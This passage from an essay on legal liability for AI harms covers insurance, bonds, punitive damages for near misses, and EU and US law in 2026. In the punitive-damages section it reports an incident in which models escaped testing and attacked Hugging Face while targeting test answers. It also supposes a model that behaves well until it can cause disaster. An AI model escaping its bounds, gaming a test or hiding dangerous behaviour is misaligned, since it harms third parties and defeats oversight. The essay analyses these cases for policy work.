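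Cyber insurance has often resembled this second case. Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers mostly assess customers through questionnaires that miss how companies have set up their defences, and base premiums on revenue or industry. Insurers also lacked data on many kinds of attack and misjudged how the threat would change. After an unexpected wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, they doubled or tripled premiums for many customers.

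Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to have even more trouble with AI, because developers and researchers disagree about which safeguards work. *Operational Agency* (2026), however, predicts that AI insurers will eventually tie premiums to particular safety practices, as specialised cyber insurers have begun to do. That seems plausible for common accidents, such as a chatbot quoting the wrong price, but insurers can't gain useful experience of catastrophes by waiting for claims.

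Making the developer pay the first part of any claim would help. With a $500 million deductible, the developer in the example would again have $1 billion at stake, including its own loss, and would spend $43.2 million even if its premium were fixed. The developer would have to prove each year that it could still pay the deductible. A regulator would also have to stop the developer from running its models if the policy lapsed, since a company short of cash might well stop paying premiums.

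For now, many insurers are moving away from the risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to exclude them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the US industry, released optional exclusions for generative AI, available from January 2026. The Financial Times had earlier reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the amount far lower. Even $300 million would cover only 7% of outsiders' losses in the worked example.

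Despite these exclusions, some insurers already sell special policies for AI risk. But if a government required $5 billion of cover and nobody sold it, the rule would amount to a ban. The US nuclear industry avoids this problem by sharing the risk. Each reactor's owner buys about $500 million of private cover, and if an accident costs more than that, all the owners contribute to a pool of about $16 billion. Federal law limits their liability to roughly that total. An AI pool could give developers a reason to check one another's safety, since each would pay for the others' accidents. But with so few members, it might be too small to cover a disaster that several of them caused together.

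### Bonds, parent companies and investors

With a bond, no insurer has to judge the developer's safety. The developer sets aside money that its ordinary creditors can't reach, and victims collect from that money after an accident. If the developer sets aside $2 billion in a good year, a later downturn doesn't reduce the amount it stands to lose, so it still has an incentive to spend $69.4 million on security.

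The drawback of a bond is that the developer can't use the money for anything else. If the developer could earn 3 percentage points more a year on it elsewhere, a $2 billion bond costs $60 million a year. Keeping the stake at $2 billion instead of $1 billion lowers the combined total of the developer's spending and everyone's expected losses by $66.5 million, so the benefit only just exceeds the cost. When the developer is desperate for cash, the cost could easily be greater than the benefit. Regulators should therefore collect the money while developers can raise it cheaply, and resist later requests to release it.

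Governments could also make parent companies or investors pay when a developer can't. Akey and Appel's results suggest that this would raise safety spending, at least where a parent controls its subsidiary. Google DeepMind's parent, for example, could pay far more than the division could alone. Parent liability wouldn't apply to an independent start-up, and it could lead rich companies to leave the most dangerous work to start-ups.

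Something similar may have happened with industrial hazards. Ringleb and Wiggins estimated in 1990 that attempts to escape liability had increased the number of small US corporations by roughly 20% by 1980. If Google were liable for companies it owned but not for those it paid under a licence, it would have one more reason to prefer licences.

Investor liability could close that gap, but a pension fund with 0.1% of a developer's shares has no influence over the developer's safety tests. Making such investors pay would mainly make it more expensive for the whole industry to raise money. Liability makes more sense for an investor or business partner that chooses directors, supplies the computing power or decides when to release a model, although courts would then have to decide how much influence makes a company liable.

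### Punishing near misses

No bond or parent company can cover a disaster that kills millions of people. In Noema, Weil notes that once the damage would bankrupt a company and exhaust its insurance, a larger disaster costs the company nothing more. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes charging punitive damages (payments on top of the victim's actual loss) for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of a catastrophe.

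Suppose a flaw in a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $1 billion. A developer that can lose at most $100 billion would count only $10 million of that. Now suppose the flaw also has a 1% chance of causing a minor accident first. If a court charged $100 billion for that accident, the developer's expected payment would be the full $1 billion, and it would have the right incentive to fix the flaw.

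Punitive damages might apply to OpenAI's July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Porcaro describes the known loss of data as fairly benign, since the models were targeting answers to a test. Ordinary damages would therefore be small and would give OpenAI little extra reason to prevent a worse escape. A punitive award could reflect the harm the same failure might have caused if the models had targeted something more dangerous.

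However, the company must be able to pay the punitive damages too. If the minor accident in the example had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the court would have to award $1 trillion, ten times what the developer could lose. Weil concedes that the approach works poorly for dangers that don't cause minor accidents first. It would not work at all for a system that behaved well until it could cause a disaster.

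A developer might also prevent the minor accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts this objection and says punitive damages should depend heavily on how closely the two risks are linked. Courts would need evidence about that link and an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and experts disagree widely about both. US law also limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the victim's actual loss would rarely be constitutional, so punitive damages for a near miss that cost $1 million would usually be less than $10 million.

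### The law in December 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products put on sale after December 9, 2026. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage or loss of personal data caused by a defect. They do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to hand over evidence and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one.

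The directive covers less of the worked example than this suggests. Only individuals can claim, so the hospitals and banks that lost $4.5 billion would get nothing under it. Patients hurt by a hospital's failure might have a claim, but they would have to show that a defect in the AI product caused their injury. The directive doesn't cover financial losses without injury or property damage.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to prove fault and causation in other cases. In February 2025 it announced that it would drop the proposal for lack of agreement, and it later did so. Jahangir (2026) writes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with AI agents have revived the idea, partly because it is unclear who should pay when a model causes harm during testing. Until the EU passes a new law, most of these claims will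 fall under national law.

In the United States, victims mostly rely on state negligence and product liability law. State courts often reject negligence claims by strangers to the defendant who lost only money, which could exclude much of the harm from a cyberattack. Families have been suing OpenAI since August 2025, when the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that eight state attorneys general sued the company under consumer protection laws in October 2026 over harm to minors.

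Members of Congress have proposed several liability rules, but none is law. The draft SAFE AI Act, which has sponsors from both parties, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. That wording fits a model that escapes from a test and attacks another company, but it may not fit a stolen model that does what the thief intends. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

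Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers, Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would generally require anyone suing over a dangerous design to show that the developer could have used a reasonable alternative. This requirement would work well if the developer left out a standard filter, but badly if nobody yet knew how to make the model safe.

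The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, makes the most demanding proposal. Its model state law would impose strict liability on developers of the most capable AI models for catastrophic harm and ban contracts that force others to cover a developer's damages. Without that ban, a developer could make a hospital that uses its model pay for accidents the hospital can't prevent. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would instead shield developers from liability for critical harms they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

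If the Illinois shield covered every loss to outsiders in the worked example, the developer's best budget would return to $24.7 million. Publishing the protocol could still encourage some spending, but the developer would write it itself.

### The case against wider liability

Strict liability can keep a product off the market even if its benefits far exceed its harms. Suppose a model would create $10 billion of benefits and $1 billion of unavoidable harm, but earn its developer only $500 million in profit before liability. If the developer must pay for all the harm, it won't release the model, and the world loses $9 billion in net benefits. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that US innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created, so this is a serious problem. If AI speeds up medical research, the lost benefits could include saved lives.

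A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. That answers the objection only if developers also get paid for most of the good they do. A negligence rule handles the problem better, because the developer in this example could release the model and owe nothing if it had taken reasonable care. Governments could also keep strict liability and subsidise research that has large public benefits.

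Liability has stopped companies from supplying useful products. In the 1980s a small company called Vitek made jaw implants coated with Teflon, a plastic it bought from DuPont. The implants broke down in patients' bodies, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont instead. The Teflon in each implant was worth a few cents. DuPont won nearly all of the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars on its defence. DuPont and other suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

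In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Galasso and Luo measured the damage by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after 1990. Implant patents fell by about a third relative to the others, although the makers of other implants had done nothing wrong. A few AI companies likewise supply models to thousands of businesses. If one of those businesses can't pay its victims, the victims have good reason to sue the supplier, which might then refuse to serve hospitals or schools. Kahn warns that developers could respond by moving into their customers' businesses, and that strict liability could restrict open-source AI, whose developers can't control what users do with it.

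Wider liability may also do little for safety where other pressures already work. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) discusses studies of private aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine that found no clear effect of product liability on accidents. Polinsky and Shavell argue that regulators and worried customers already push the makers of widely sold products towards safety. Shavell doubts the value of liability for such products even though he did much to explain why it encourages care. Legal costs are also often about as large as the money that victims receive.

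Liability could even make safety work worse. Schwarcz and Wolff describe how lawyers for companies hit by cyberattacks sometimes keep investigators from recording what went wrong, in case the victims' lawyers obtain the report. An AI developer could do the same after an escape, and its rivals would learn nothing from the incident. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) warns that relying on liability alone may also make companies too cautious when a technology is new and its risks are uncertain.

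The judgment-proof problem also gives the weakest companies an advantage. Under full liability, a rich developer in the worked example spends $121.4 million on security, while a rival with $1 billion to lose spends $43.2 million and can charge its customers less. Some business could move to the rival, which is more likely to lose its model and less able to pay for the damage. A liability law without an insurance or bond requirement might therefore make the industry less safe.

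Most of these objections are strongest for ordinary products, where customers notice failures and can buy from someone else. They are weaker for harms from a stolen model or an escaped agent, because the victims never chose the developer and can't punish it by leaving. Strict liability is best suited to harms to strangers that the developer could afford to pay for. For larger disasters, liability comes too late to compensate anyone, and a regulator would have to require the safety work in advance.
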